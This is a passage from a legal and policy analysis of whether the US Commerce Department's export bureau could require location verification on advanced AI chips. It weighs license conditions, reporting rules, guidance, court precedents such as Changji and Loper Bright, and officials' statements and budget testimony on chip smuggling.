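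A holder that reported late, lied or kept no records would violate the EAR, but the original sale would remain lawful. The penalty for a missing report would therefore probably be much smaller than the penalty for an unlicensed shipment. BIS might struggle to connect a missing report to any transaction, in which case the maximum penalty would be $300,000. An honest company would prefer these terms to the risk of losing an exclusion. A smuggler with a $50 million shipment might treat $300,000 as a business expense, though a deliberate lie could also lead to criminal charges.

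Reports from smugglers could still be useful because BIS can compare them with other records. If Nvidia reports selling 2,000 GPUs to a company in Bangkok and the company reports 1,400, BIS can ask about the other 600. If two companies report the same serial number, at least one of them is wrong. A false report also gives BIS an address to inspect. Because smugglers can move labels, BIS should require holders to report each chip's built-in identifier whenever they can read it.

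Enforcement abroad would be uneven. BIS can collect penalties from foreign companies that have business to protect. In June 2026, for example, the German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a license. Bosch had disclosed the shipments itself. A shell company would probably ignore the duty, but that would at least be a violation BIS could act on without proving that any chips had reached China.

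### Guidance and warning signs

The quickest option is guidance, which doesn't require a rule. On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, BIS published *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which lists eleven "red flags," or warning signs, for companies that sell AI chips. They include a customer that first bought advanced chips after October 2022, an unknown installation address, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips.

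BIS also recommended that sellers ask the data center for a written attestation and confirm it with a site visit or an independent auditor. It advised extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, and said a customer's unwillingness to attest "may be a red flag."

The document does not mention ping-based verification. BIS could add a twelfth warning sign at any time for customers that refuse to turn on location reporting on chips that support it.

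This would put no new duty on the customer and would affect the exporter only indirectly. Many export controls apply when a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or destination. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer when someone ignores or avoids the evidence. Suppose Nvidia ships 1,000 GPUs to a new company in Johor that refuses location reporting without giving a reason. Nvidia has violated nothing if the GPUs stay there, but if they turn up in Shenzhen, BIS can argue that Nvidia ignored a written warning.

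The effect would depend on how sellers reacted. Large companies with compliance departments often treat BIS's recommendations as close to mandatory, and might refuse to sell to a customer that declined location checks. Other sellers would ask why, and some customers would have a good reason, such as a bank that keeps its GPUs off outside networks for security. BIS could suggest an inspection in those cases, so that only a customer that refused every kind of check would look suspicious.

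BIS can also write a red flag into a regulation, as it did in the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. That rule extended certain trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company. It also made significant minority ownership a red flag that requires the exporter to investigate further. If BIS adopted a similar provision on location, an exporter that skipped the investigation would be in a much weaker position than one that had ignored advice.

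BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule from November 10, about six weeks after the rule was published. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later document extending the suspension. The suspension would give chipmakers that remember the Diffusion Rule another reason to be cautious.

Guidance is weaker still, because it can only explain existing duties. In May 2025, for example, BIS advised that selling chips to a data center that trains AI models for Chinese companies might require a license, but only if the seller knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. The existing rules went no further, so BIS had to amend the EAR in November 2026 to require a license for large amounts of ordinary commercial computing.

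BIS seemed careful about this limit in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* of May 31, 2026, which concerns Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The guidance explained that a license requirement dating from November 2023 still applied, even though the Diffusion Rule had moved it to another section of the EAR and BIS had stopped enforcing the rest of that rule. It did not announce a new requirement.

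The chairman of the House Select Committee on China drew the same distinction in August, when he asked BIS to remove doubts about the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. BIS could issue guidance confirming that the requirement was still in force, which he described as "not a new action," or publish a rule establishing the requirement separately. BIS has no general location-check requirement for guidance to confirm. Guidance could encourage sellers to ask for verification, but BIS could not penalize a company merely for declining to provide it.

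### Letters to named companies

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by writing to it. As of March 2024, Part 744 of the EAR allows BIS to inform a company that it needs a license for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will serve a forbidden use or user (BIS, *Control Policy*, 2024). Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters. BIS doesn't publish them, and the requirement begins when the company receives the letter.

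The best-known recent case concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Its TPP was about 2,400, half the main threshold, so Nvidia could sell it there without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it now needed a license for the H20 and for any other chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. AMD reported that the requirement also covered its MI308 chip. By July, the government had told Nvidia that it would grant licenses.

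A letter would work well when smuggling routes change suddenly. If smugglers moved from Malaysia to the Philippines, BIS could tell Nvidia within days that it needed a license to sell advanced chips to new buyers there. BIS could then make location checks a condition of each license. That condition would create the duty to verify, since the letter would only require Nvidia to apply. If Nvidia shipped without a license after receiving the letter, it could hardly claim that it hadn't known about the requirement.

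The letter would bind only Nvidia. A server builder that already had GPUs in stock could keep selling them in Manila unless BIS wrote to it too, and BIS might not know about a small distributor until after the chips had gone. Because the letters are private, other sellers might not learn about the risk. A company that received one could also complain that its competitors had not.

In August 2022, BIS sent letters telling Nvidia and AMD that they needed licenses to sell their most advanced AI chips to China, and in October it put similar restrictions into a rule for all exporters. It could introduce location checks in the same order, starting with letters to the few companies that design most of these chips and writing the general rule once it knew how many of the chips respond to the checks.

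## How far procedure and the courts limit Commerce

BIS has more procedural freedom than most federal agencies. It can usually publish a binding rule without first asking for public comment, and a company that argues in court that the rule exceeds ECRA must meet an unusually demanding test. A location requirement could therefore survive a lawsuit even if the judges doubted that BIS had read the statute correctly.

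### What BIS may skip

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, most federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments, and wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. People harmed by the rule can then sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency explained it badly, ignored important evidence or lacked the power to issue it.

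Section 1762 of ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), § 4821(a), exempts export control "functions exercised under this subchapter" from nearly all of the APA, including its provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. Because the exemption covers functions, it applies to license conditions and letters to individual companies as well as to general rules.

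BIS must still offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. An operator in Johor accused of ignoring weekly location checks could contest the accusation at that hearing, but could not use the APA to challenge the requirement itself.

Arms exports have a similar exemption, though a narrower one on its face. *Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of the federal firearms bureau (ATF), exempts functions under the main arms export statute from the APA's sections on rulemaking and adjudication. It does not mention the sections on judicial review, which ECRA's exemption also covers.

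The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invokes section 1762 in a standard paragraph near the end of its rules. In the January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, BIS cited the section as the reason it did not have to propose the rule first, allow public participation or delay the effective date, and the rule took effect on the day it was published. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9, uses almost identical wording. In it, BIS added that it had not considered the comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule and would do so in later rulemakings.

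The exemption also means BIS does not have to analyze how a rule would affect small businesses, because agencies must do so only when the law requires them to propose a rule first. BIS therefore prepared no such analysis for either rule, and would not need one for a location rule, even if it affected small server builders.

BIS does more than ECRA requires when it issues an interim final rule and invites comments afterwards, as it did for the AI Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 rule. Comments would be useful for a location rule, since chipmakers know which chip models can sign a location report and BIS may not. But nobody could sue BIS under the APA for ignoring them.

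### What still applies

The most practical constraint is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which ECRA does not override. Under the Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for failing to provide information unless the request carries a valid control number from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). BIS restates this limit in its own rules.

Suppose BIS orders everyone who holds advanced chips to report the chips' serial numbers and addresses twice a year. The order could take effect immediately, but a holder that sent nothing would have a complete defense until OMB approved the reporting form. Approval normally involves two rounds of public comment, of 60 and 30 days, so the reporting requirement would normally go through public comment even if the order itself did not. BIS could ask OMB for emergency approval to avoid the wait.

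BIS can sometimes use an approval it already has. In January, it placed the new laboratory test reports under an existing approval for licensing duties, which assumes 10 minutes per submission, and estimated only a minimal increase in the total burden. A few location reports from licensed buyers might fit there too. A worldwide inventory of GPUs would not. (The paperwork law generally covers identical requests to ten or more people, so a condition written for a single license may fall outside it altogether.)

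OMB also reviews "significant" rules before publication, under a 1993 executive order. BIS classified the H200 rule as significant and the November 9 extension as not significant. A general location rule would almost certainly be significant. It would probably be exempt from a separate Trump administration order that requires agencies to cut old rules when they add new ones, because BIS could say, as it did in January, that the rule mainly benefits national security.

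A company cannot enforce these executive orders in court, but the White House can use the review to delay or stop a rule it dislikes. The review matters much less when the White House wants the rule, as it did with the November rule, which its National Security Council helped write.

Before BIS amends the EAR, the President must also tell the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee what the amendment is for, under § 4821(c) of the U.S. Code. The provision sets no waiting period and gives the committees no veto. It doesn't apply to license conditions, because those don't amend the EAR.

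The Congressional Review Act also requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress, which can cancel it by a joint resolution that the President signs or that Congress passes over a veto. A rule with large economic effects normally cannot take effect for 60 days, though the agency can waive the wait for good cause. The Government Accountability Office's finding on the May 2025 announcement about the Diffusion Rule shows that even a press release can count as a rule under the Act, so putting a location requirement in "guidance" might not let BIS avoid congressional review.

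The exemption also leaves in place the interagency review of license applications.

### Constitutional claims

ECRA does not mention constitutional claims, and courts are very reluctant to read a statute as barring them. But most constitutional claims against a location requirement would be weak. A Malaysian company with no property or presence in the United States would struggle to claim constitutional rights at all. An American cloud company with a data center in Johor could claim them, and would have a plausible case if BIS ordered it, without compensation or a chance to respond, to turn off GPUs it already owned. Its case would be much weaker if BIS only asked where the GPUs were.

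Charging exporters for location verification could cause more trouble, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court allows a "user fee," which pays for a government service and roughly matches the exporter's use of it. If a government network of ping servers cost $12.5 million a year and checked a million chips, a fee of $12.50 per chip would fit that description. A charge of 1% of the price, or $250 on a $25,000 GPU, would look more like a tax.

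Even the smaller fee could conflict with ECRA's ban on fees connected with license applications. The Congressional Research Service found no court decision interpreting the ban, so BIS would have little guidance.

### Who would sue

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff with something at stake and a reason to sue, and exporters often lack the reason. The Congressional Research Service makes this point about the government's 25% share of H200 revenue. Nvidia might have a good legal argument against paying, but if it won, the government could refuse the licenses, and Nvidia would lose the sales. Two shareholders sued Nvidia in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not for the court to cancel the arrangement.

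The same reasoning applies to a location condition. If BIS approves 8,000 GPUs for Johor on condition that they respond to weekly checks, Nvidia gains very little by persuading a court that the condition is unlawful, because BIS could then deny the license. A general rule gives more companies a reason to sue. A chipmaker that now sells to Poland without a license would be worse off under a rule that required one, and winning in court would let it sell without one again.

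### What a challenger would have to prove

Because challengers can't use the APA, their main remaining claim is that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or "beyond its powers." The leading case on ECRA is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes about agencies.

Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the US government says China has imprisoned Uyghurs and forced them to work. In July 2020, Commerce put Changji and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List for human rights abuses, which cut them off from most US exports. Changji denied using forced labor and asked Commerce to reconsider. It also sued and asked for an injunction to suspend the listing during the case.

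Changji had a respectable statutory argument. ECRA directs the Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten the United States "pursuant to the policy set forth in" a particular subparagraph, which covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear three subparagraphs later. Changji argued that Commerce could therefore list companies only for the purposes in the cited subparagraph.

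Under the D.C. Circuit's test, a challenger must establish all of the following:

- Congress barred ordinary court review only by implication, without saying so expressly.
- The challenger has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory."

The court decided the case on the last requirement. It explained that the error must be so extreme that the agency had almost no jurisdiction to act, and that an ordinary misreading of a statute isn't enough. The judges compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in football, and upheld the lower court's refusal to grant an injunction.

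Commerce won largely because of ECRA's catch-all, § 4813(a)(16), which permits "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. ECRA's policy statement includes protecting human rights, so the court held, without asking whether the listing was indispensable, that listing human rights abusers carried out the Act and fell "comfortably" within the catch-all. Nothing else in ECRA prohibited the listing.

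This helps BIS with location verification. Congress included "robust capabilities in monitoring" in the same policy statement, so BIS could argue that checking where chips are carries out the Act in the same way. Changji argued that when Congress lists some purposes, it excludes the others, and the court called that idea "a feeble helper" in disputes about agencies. A chipmaker might make a very similar argument, that ECRA controls transfers and omits product features, and that argument now looks weaker too. The chipmaker would still need to find a sentence in ECRA that forbids BIS to require location verification, and there doesn't seem to be one.

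Attacking BIS's evidence would not help a challenger either. Changji also argued that Commerce had broken its own regulation by failing to give specific facts. The court doubted that an *ultra vires* claim could rest on a regulation, and said it would not examine the agency's factual findings or the quality of its explanation. If BIS required location checks without showing that they worked on older GPUs, the trade associations could reasonably object, but they probably could not raise that objection in court.

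Companies do better under statutes that allow ordinary review. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, the Chinese drone maker DJI challenged its place on the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies. It argued that the department had denied it due process, lacked evidence and explained its decision inadequately. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit reversed part of the lower court's judgment for the government and sent the case back. Changji could not get the court to consider two of these three kinds of argument.

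*Changji* is a limited precedent. The court was deciding only whether the company was likely to win, and the Entity List was an old tool that Commerce was using for a newer purpose. At oral argument, Changji's lawyers conceded that ECRA would probably allow a separate list for human rights abusers, so the remaining dispute was over which list Commerce should have used. A chipmaker would not make a similar concession about hardware features. The decision also binds only federal courts in Washington, so a company based in California might sue there and hope for a more generous standard.

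### After Loper Bright

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. A chipmaker could argue that they no longer have to accept BIS's reading of "measures for compliance" as including a feature inside a GPU, even if that reading is reasonable.

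*Loper Bright* matters less here than it does for most agencies. The Court relied mainly on § 706 of the APA, which requires courts to decide questions of law, and ECRA makes § 706 inapplicable. The *Changji* test also survives because it never depended on *Chevron*, and the D.C. Circuit described it as harder on challengers than *Chevron* was. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), decided a year after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court described *ultra vires* review as very narrow and repeated the Hail Mary comparison.

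*Loper Bright* could still weaken the part of *Changji* in which the D.C. Circuit gave the government extra deference because ECRA concerns foreign policy and national security. The Congressional Research Service says *Loper Bright* may call into question the deference courts have traditionally given the President under tariff statutes, and a challenger could make the same argument about export controls.

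Even if a court dropped all deference and asked only for the best reading of ECRA, a license condition should still pass easily, because § 4813(a)(5) expressly lets the Secretary impose conditions. *Loper Bright* also recognizes that Congress may give an agency discretion, and that courts then enforce the limits of that discretion. A direct order to redesign every GPU would be a much closer case, and BIS might well lose it under that approach. Under the *Changji* test, BIS would probably still win, because adopting a doubtful reading of the statute falls far short of violating a clear prohibition.

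### After Learning Resources

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026) is the best recent authority for opponents of a broad mandate. President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. His claimed power to set tariffs on any country, at any rate, for any length of time depended on the words "regulate" and "importation," and six justices held that those words did not grant it.

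Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has an extraordinary new power. Roberts cited earlier cases, including one from 2022 in which the Court refused to read a law about "safe and healthful working conditions" as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million Americans. He also thought it telling that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's first half century.

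A chipmaker could adapt this reasoning to a general location mandate. BIS has never used ECRA to require a feature in a commercial product. The phrase "measures for compliance" is about as general as "safe and healthful working conditions." A rule requiring location verification in every advanced GPU would affect one of the world's most valuable industries, and the bills on the subject show that Congress can name location verification explicitly when it intends to address it.

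The chipmaker could add that the Supreme Court asked only whether IEEPA granted the power and did not require the challengers to find a clear prohibition. If judges saw a BIS mandate as a similar overreach, they might be less willing to apply the *Changji* test. But the two statutes differ on this point, because Congress expressly exempted ECRA from the APA's review provisions.

BIS has several good replies. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Location verification raises no revenue. The tariffs were also larger in scale. The government itself predicted that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion, and only the broadest location mandate would approach the sums in the major questions cases.

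ECRA's wording is also better for the government than IEEPA's. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the President take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and the Supreme Court upheld license fees under that law in 1976. In 2026, the Court contrasted Section 232 with IEEPA, describing this language as sweeping and absent from IEEPA. ECRA's catch-all is worded somewhat similarly, although "as is necessary" leaves less to the official's own judgment than "as he deems necessary."

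The decision does weaken one argument for BIS. The government had argued that a power to prohibit imports must include the milder power to tax them, and the Court answered that tariffs are different in kind. BIS similarly argues that its power to refuse a license includes the power to approve one with conditions. The Court's answer hardly matters for license conditions, because Congress separately granted the power to impose them in § 4813(a)(5). But BIS could not rely on its power to refuse a license to justify a requirement that isn't attached to a license or license exception.

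It is also doubtful that a majority would apply the major questions doctrine to export controls. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought the doctrine unnecessary. Justice Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Alito joined, would have made an exception for foreign affairs. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that exception for tariffs but left open whether it covers "other powers that implicate foreign affairs." Only three justices therefore used the doctrine against the President, and they did not decide whether it applies to national security controls on exports.

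The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to see an advantage in presenting new rules as extensions of old ones. In the November 2026 rule, it called its new restriction on data centers "a logical extension of existing controls." It could describe a location rule the same way if it wrote the rule as a license requirement for transfers and pointed to older duties such as post-shipment checks. That description would be less convincing for an order that told Nvidia what to build.

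### The pending bill

Opponents might also argue that Congress would not be considering the Chip Security Act if BIS already had the power to require location verification. Changji tried this argument with a stronger example, because both houses had passed versions of a bill that would have added serious human rights abuses to the purposes of the Entity List. It said the change would be pointless if Commerce could already list companies for that reason.

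The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument. The bill would have settled the dispute the parties were litigating. It would also have required the Secretary to list abusers, which existing law only allowed. The court added that what Congress does after passing a law is not a legitimate guide to its meaning, and that an unenacted bill certainly cannot create a clear legal command.

Each point applies to the Chip Security Act. The bill would require Commerce to do something that ECRA may permit but does not require. Members can support it whether or not they think BIS already has the power, and the Congress that enacted ECRA in 2018 could not have relied on the bill, which came later.

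Courts sometimes take note of what Congress has declined to enact. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a major questions case, the Supreme Court remarked that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected programs like the one the agency had adopted. If Congress voted down location verification several times, that could give opponents a stronger argument than a pending bill does. A new statute expressly forbidding the requirement would matter far more than either, because BIS could not use ECRA's catch-all to impose what other law prohibits.

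### The instruments ranked by legal risk

No court has ruled on a location requirement for chips, so the ranking below is based on analysis. "Risk" means the chance that a court would block the requirement if BIS drafted it competently.

| Instrument | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance that treats refusal of location checks as a warning sign | Very low | It creates no new duty. The risk rises if BIS punishes companies merely for ignoring it. |
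| Condition in a new license | Very low | ECRA expressly allows conditions, and an exporter who wins in court may lose the license. |
| Trusted-buyer status or a license exception | Low | Buyers can decline, and ordinary licenses remain available. |
| Letter requiring a named company to seek licenses, followed by a condition | Low | BIS has used such letters before, though a company could complain that BIS had singled it out. |
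| Rule requiring holders to report where their chips are | Low to moderate | ECRA expressly lets BIS demand information. BIS needs paperwork approval before it can penalize silence. |
| General license requirement, with an exemption for verifiable chips | Moderate | It controls transfers, but it would affect many sales and push manufacturers to change their products. |
| Direct order to build location verification into every chip, including those for US customers | High | It looks like a product standard, and chips sold and used at home involve no export. |
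| Ban on running chips already delivered unless their owners verify the location | High | It regulates continued use without any new transfer, and owners could claim that BIS had taken their property. |

A general license requirement would be more open to legal challenge than a reporting rule. A reporting rule only requires a company to provide information that it has or can get from an audit. Under a general license requirement, a chipmaker whose product can't be verified could lose sales in Poland that it makes freely today. It would then have a reason to sue and a serious argument that BIS was using export licenses to set a product standard. BIS would still be more likely than not to win, because it would be deciding which chips may be exported without its permission, as it already does with TPP thresholds.

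BIS could reduce the risk by accepting audits for chips that can't return a signed report. The rule would then require companies to show where their chips are without requiring any particular hardware, and the argument about product design would be much weaker. BIS could also explain in the rule how it weighed the costs, even though nobody could sue under the APA if it did not. A judge would probably be less inclined to find that BIS had ignored the limits in ECRA if BIS had discussed them.

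The *Changji* test matters most for the two high-risk orders. Even if BIS exceeded its authority, a challenger would have to identify a clear prohibition, and the best candidate is the Act's basic limit to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. That limit is fairly clear for a GPU that a factory in Texas sells to a data center in Ohio, but less clear for a GPU in Johor that has not moved in two years, because BIS could argue that it needs to know whether the chip has been reexported.

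## What the AI Action Plan asked for and what Commerce has said and done

In July 2025, the White House told Commerce to look into location verification, but Commerce has still not announced a requirement. Legal doubts don't seem to be the reason, since no senior official appears to have said publicly that BIS lacks the power to impose one. When BIS's leaders have testified to Congress, they have mostly asked for more investigators and tougher penalties.

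### The recommendation of July 2025

The Trump administration made the request in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on July 23, and addressed it to Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (the President's science advisers) and the National Security Council. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, ‘Creative’ Enforcement* (2025) reports that the three were to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" in AI chips, as a way of checking that none had ended up in "countries of concern."

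Most of this wording is broad. "New and existing" covers both GPUs that can already sign a timed reply and designs not yet built. The word "features" suggests something in the chip or its software rather than an inspector's visit. To meet the plan's aim, BIS would only need to know that a GPU is not in China, not which building it is in.

Because the recommendation is only to "explore" location verification, officials could meet Nvidia, run a trial, decide the idea was not worth pursuing, and still have done everything the White House asked. It contains no deadline or request for a report, and it imposes no duty on exporters.

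McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) describes the whole document as nonbinding policy goals. Even a firmer instruction, such as "require location verification by January," would not have given BIS any new legal power. The President can tell BIS how to use the powers Congress gave it in ECRA, and an order like that would carry a lot of weight inside the government. But a chipmaker that sued over the resulting rule would still argue about ECRA, and BIS could not answer by pointing to a White House plan. (For the same reason, BIS never needed the plan's permission to act.)

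Some accounts made the recommendation sound stronger than it was. TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) reported that the administration had recommended export controls that would verify where chips are, and that legislators from both parties had applauded. CM Trade Law's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) described Commerce's task as identifying features "to impose on advanced chips." Commerce might have decided to impose such features after exploring the subject, but the White House did not tell it to.

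The White House used firmer language about inspections. It wanted Commerce to work with intelligence agencies to find where smugglers were diverting chips, and to "expand and increase end-use monitoring" in high-risk countries, especially those where BIS has no export control officer. BIS's later budget requests fit this recommendation much better than the one on location verification.

### How Michael Kratsios explained it

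Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy and helped write the plan, publicly discussed chip smuggling twice in the following two weeks. He seemed less worried about it than the plan suggests. The National (2025) reported that he told an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should." He said AI chips sit in racks weighing tonnes and are nothing like a bag of diamonds.

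The weight of a rack does little to prevent smuggling, since a company that can have racks delivered to Malaysia can also have them shipped onward. Seven months later, prosecutors in the Super Micro case alleged that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips inside complete servers.

On August 5, Kratsios told Bloomberg Television that people were discussing "software or physical changes you could make to the chips themselves" to track them better, and that the administration had explicitly included this in the plan, according to The Star's *US explores better location trackers for AI chips, official says* (2025). A requirement to change the product, including its hardware, would be the hardest kind to defend under ECRA. Kratsios did not say whether companies would have to make these changes.

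The work was at an early stage. The plan had asked for collaboration with industry, but Digital Watch's *The US considers chip tracking to prevent smuggling to China* reports that US officials had not yet spoken directly with Nvidia or AMD about tracking.

The idea had already caused trouble for Nvidia in China, where officials summoned the company's representatives the week before the interview to discuss American location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia responded publicly that its chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer points out that timing a chip's reply requires neither. But customers who distrust the feature may not care about the difference, and the administration, which wants to sell more American chips abroad, has some reason to avoid frightening them.

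### What BIS officials said in 2024

BIS had considered the idea before the plan existed. At a news conference on March 27, 2024, a reporter asked its leaders about GPS-like tracking and chips that would work only under approved conditions. Alan Estevez, then the under secretary in charge of BIS, replied that there was no "technological silver bullet." According to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*, he said "You'd have to show that it's workable" before BIS tried to mandate anything of the kind.

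Estevez was drawing on his experience at the Defense Department, where he spent a lot of time trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers and found it harder than people expect. The comparison fits chips in transit fairly well, but not installed GPUs that can answer pings.

Two of his colleagues were equally noncommittal. Matthew Axelrod, who ran enforcement, called the proposals "interesting." Thea Kendler, who ran licensing and rulemaking, said BIS already made "a very strong ask" of companies to investigate where their chips were going but did not mandate tracking.

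None of the three seems to have raised a legal obstacle. Estevez treated proof that the technology worked as the step before a mandate, which suggests he thought BIS could impose one afterwards. This is weak evidence, because he was answering a policy question at a news conference and may not have had ECRA in mind. In January 2025, however, BIS under the same administration asked some foreign data centers how they would verify that their chips had not left the approved country. That was a smaller step than a mandate, since BIS did not have to prove that any particular method worked.

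### Kessler and Peters in 2025

In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler to head BIS. In June he defended the bureau's $303 million budget request for fiscal year 2026 before a House subcommittee, presenting it as a matter of national security in the AI race (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025).

David Peters, the nominee to run enforcement, had his confirmation hearing before the Senate Banking Committee the same month. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether the administration's new AI deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed "robust safeguards" to keep chips from reaching China, which was probably the closest question to location verification at the hearing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Eyes Rigorous Enforcement of Export Controls* (2025) reports that Peters declined to answer directly, explaining that BIS's export administration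 side, not its enforcement side, handles rules and policy.

He gave Warren the same answer in writing in July. She complained that he "couldn't even answer a basic question," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Advanced by Senate Panel Commits to Vigorous Enforcement* (2025). Peters also offered to consult the committee about additional tools and resources BIS might need. That offer could cover location verification, but it did not commit him to any specific action.

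Peters was right about how BIS divides its work. If BIS wrote a location condition into a license for Johor, the export administration side would draft it, and Peters's investigators would deal with any operator that broke it. This division is awkward because the officials who see the most smuggling do not write the rules, and the person who testifies about smuggling can always say that safeguards are someone else's job.

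### Peters's testimony of February 2026

Peters was more direct about the problem on February 24, 2026, when he appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act. Huizenga opened the hearing by citing a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). When a member asked whether chip smuggling was happening, Peters answered, "Simply put, yes," and added that stopping it was the priority for export enforcement (New Kerala (2026)). Kratsios, by contrast, thought the subject got too much airtime.

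In his prepared statement, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) asked Congress for money and higher penalties. BIS would spend the money on staff, data analysis, international partnerships and training. Inflation adjustments have raised ECRA's fixed maximum penalty from $300,000 to about $374,000, but the equivalent for arms exports is about $1.2 million.

He did not mention location verification in the statement. But a higher fixed maximum penalty would strengthen a location reporting rule, because a missing report might not be tied to any transaction.

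Accounts of the questions that followed focus on other subjects. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports on smuggling and H200 sales. Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026), a short summary of the hearing, lists penalties, the Affiliates Rule, due diligence, political influence on licenses and exports to Cuba. The summary could easily have left out a brief exchange about tracking.

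### The letters from Cotton and Huizenga

Less than four weeks later, on March 20, Cotton and Huizenga wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the Super Micro indictment. They quoted statements by his own officials, including Peters's admission and Kessler's earlier remark that the smuggling BIS caught might be "just the tip of the iceberg." They also listed cases from several countries. In one, Singapore officials raided more than 20 locations and charged three people over false paperwork for chips supposedly going to Malaysia.

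According to Senator Tom Cotton's office, the two sponsors asked Lutnick to begin carrying out some of their bill's provisions, including "requiring technical anti-diversion solutions for advanced chips," while Congress considered the bill. They conceded that no tool is foolproof. They did not cite a section of ECRA or say whether they wanted a license condition, a rule or something else.

Cotton had asked for less in a letter of October 30, 2025. He proposed that Commerce work with "all willing industry partners" to put anti-diversion software and firmware on chips going to Malaysia. He suggested faster customs clearance as a reward for shipments that had it, and he quoted the Action Plan's sentence on location verification (Senator Cotton's office (2025)). He presented Malaysia as a place to test the technology and work out the details. By March, he and Huizenga wanted a requirement that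 was not limited to one country.

Commerce could probably have started the October trial without a new legal instrument, because companies would have joined voluntarily. The March request was harder to carry out, because BIS was not enforcing a general license requirement for Malaysia until November 2026, so many sales had no license to which it could attach a condition.

Lutnick does not seem to have publicly replied to the March letter. He may have replied privately, and even if he did not, his silence would not show that he thought Commerce lacked the authority.

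### The budget request of July 2026

Kessler gave his fullest account of what BIS needs on July 14, 2026, in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit "should be orders of magnitude larger." The budget request would slightly more than double the unit's size (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

| BIS enforcement | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Increase |
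|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million | 147% |
| Positions | 299 | 669 | 124% |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 | 160% |

He also sought $11.7 million and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts in export administration. They would assess products and help decide which ones need a license, which investigators must know before they can bring a case. Another $20 million would go to the program that investigates whether imports threaten national security. Those investigations support many of the President's tariffs.

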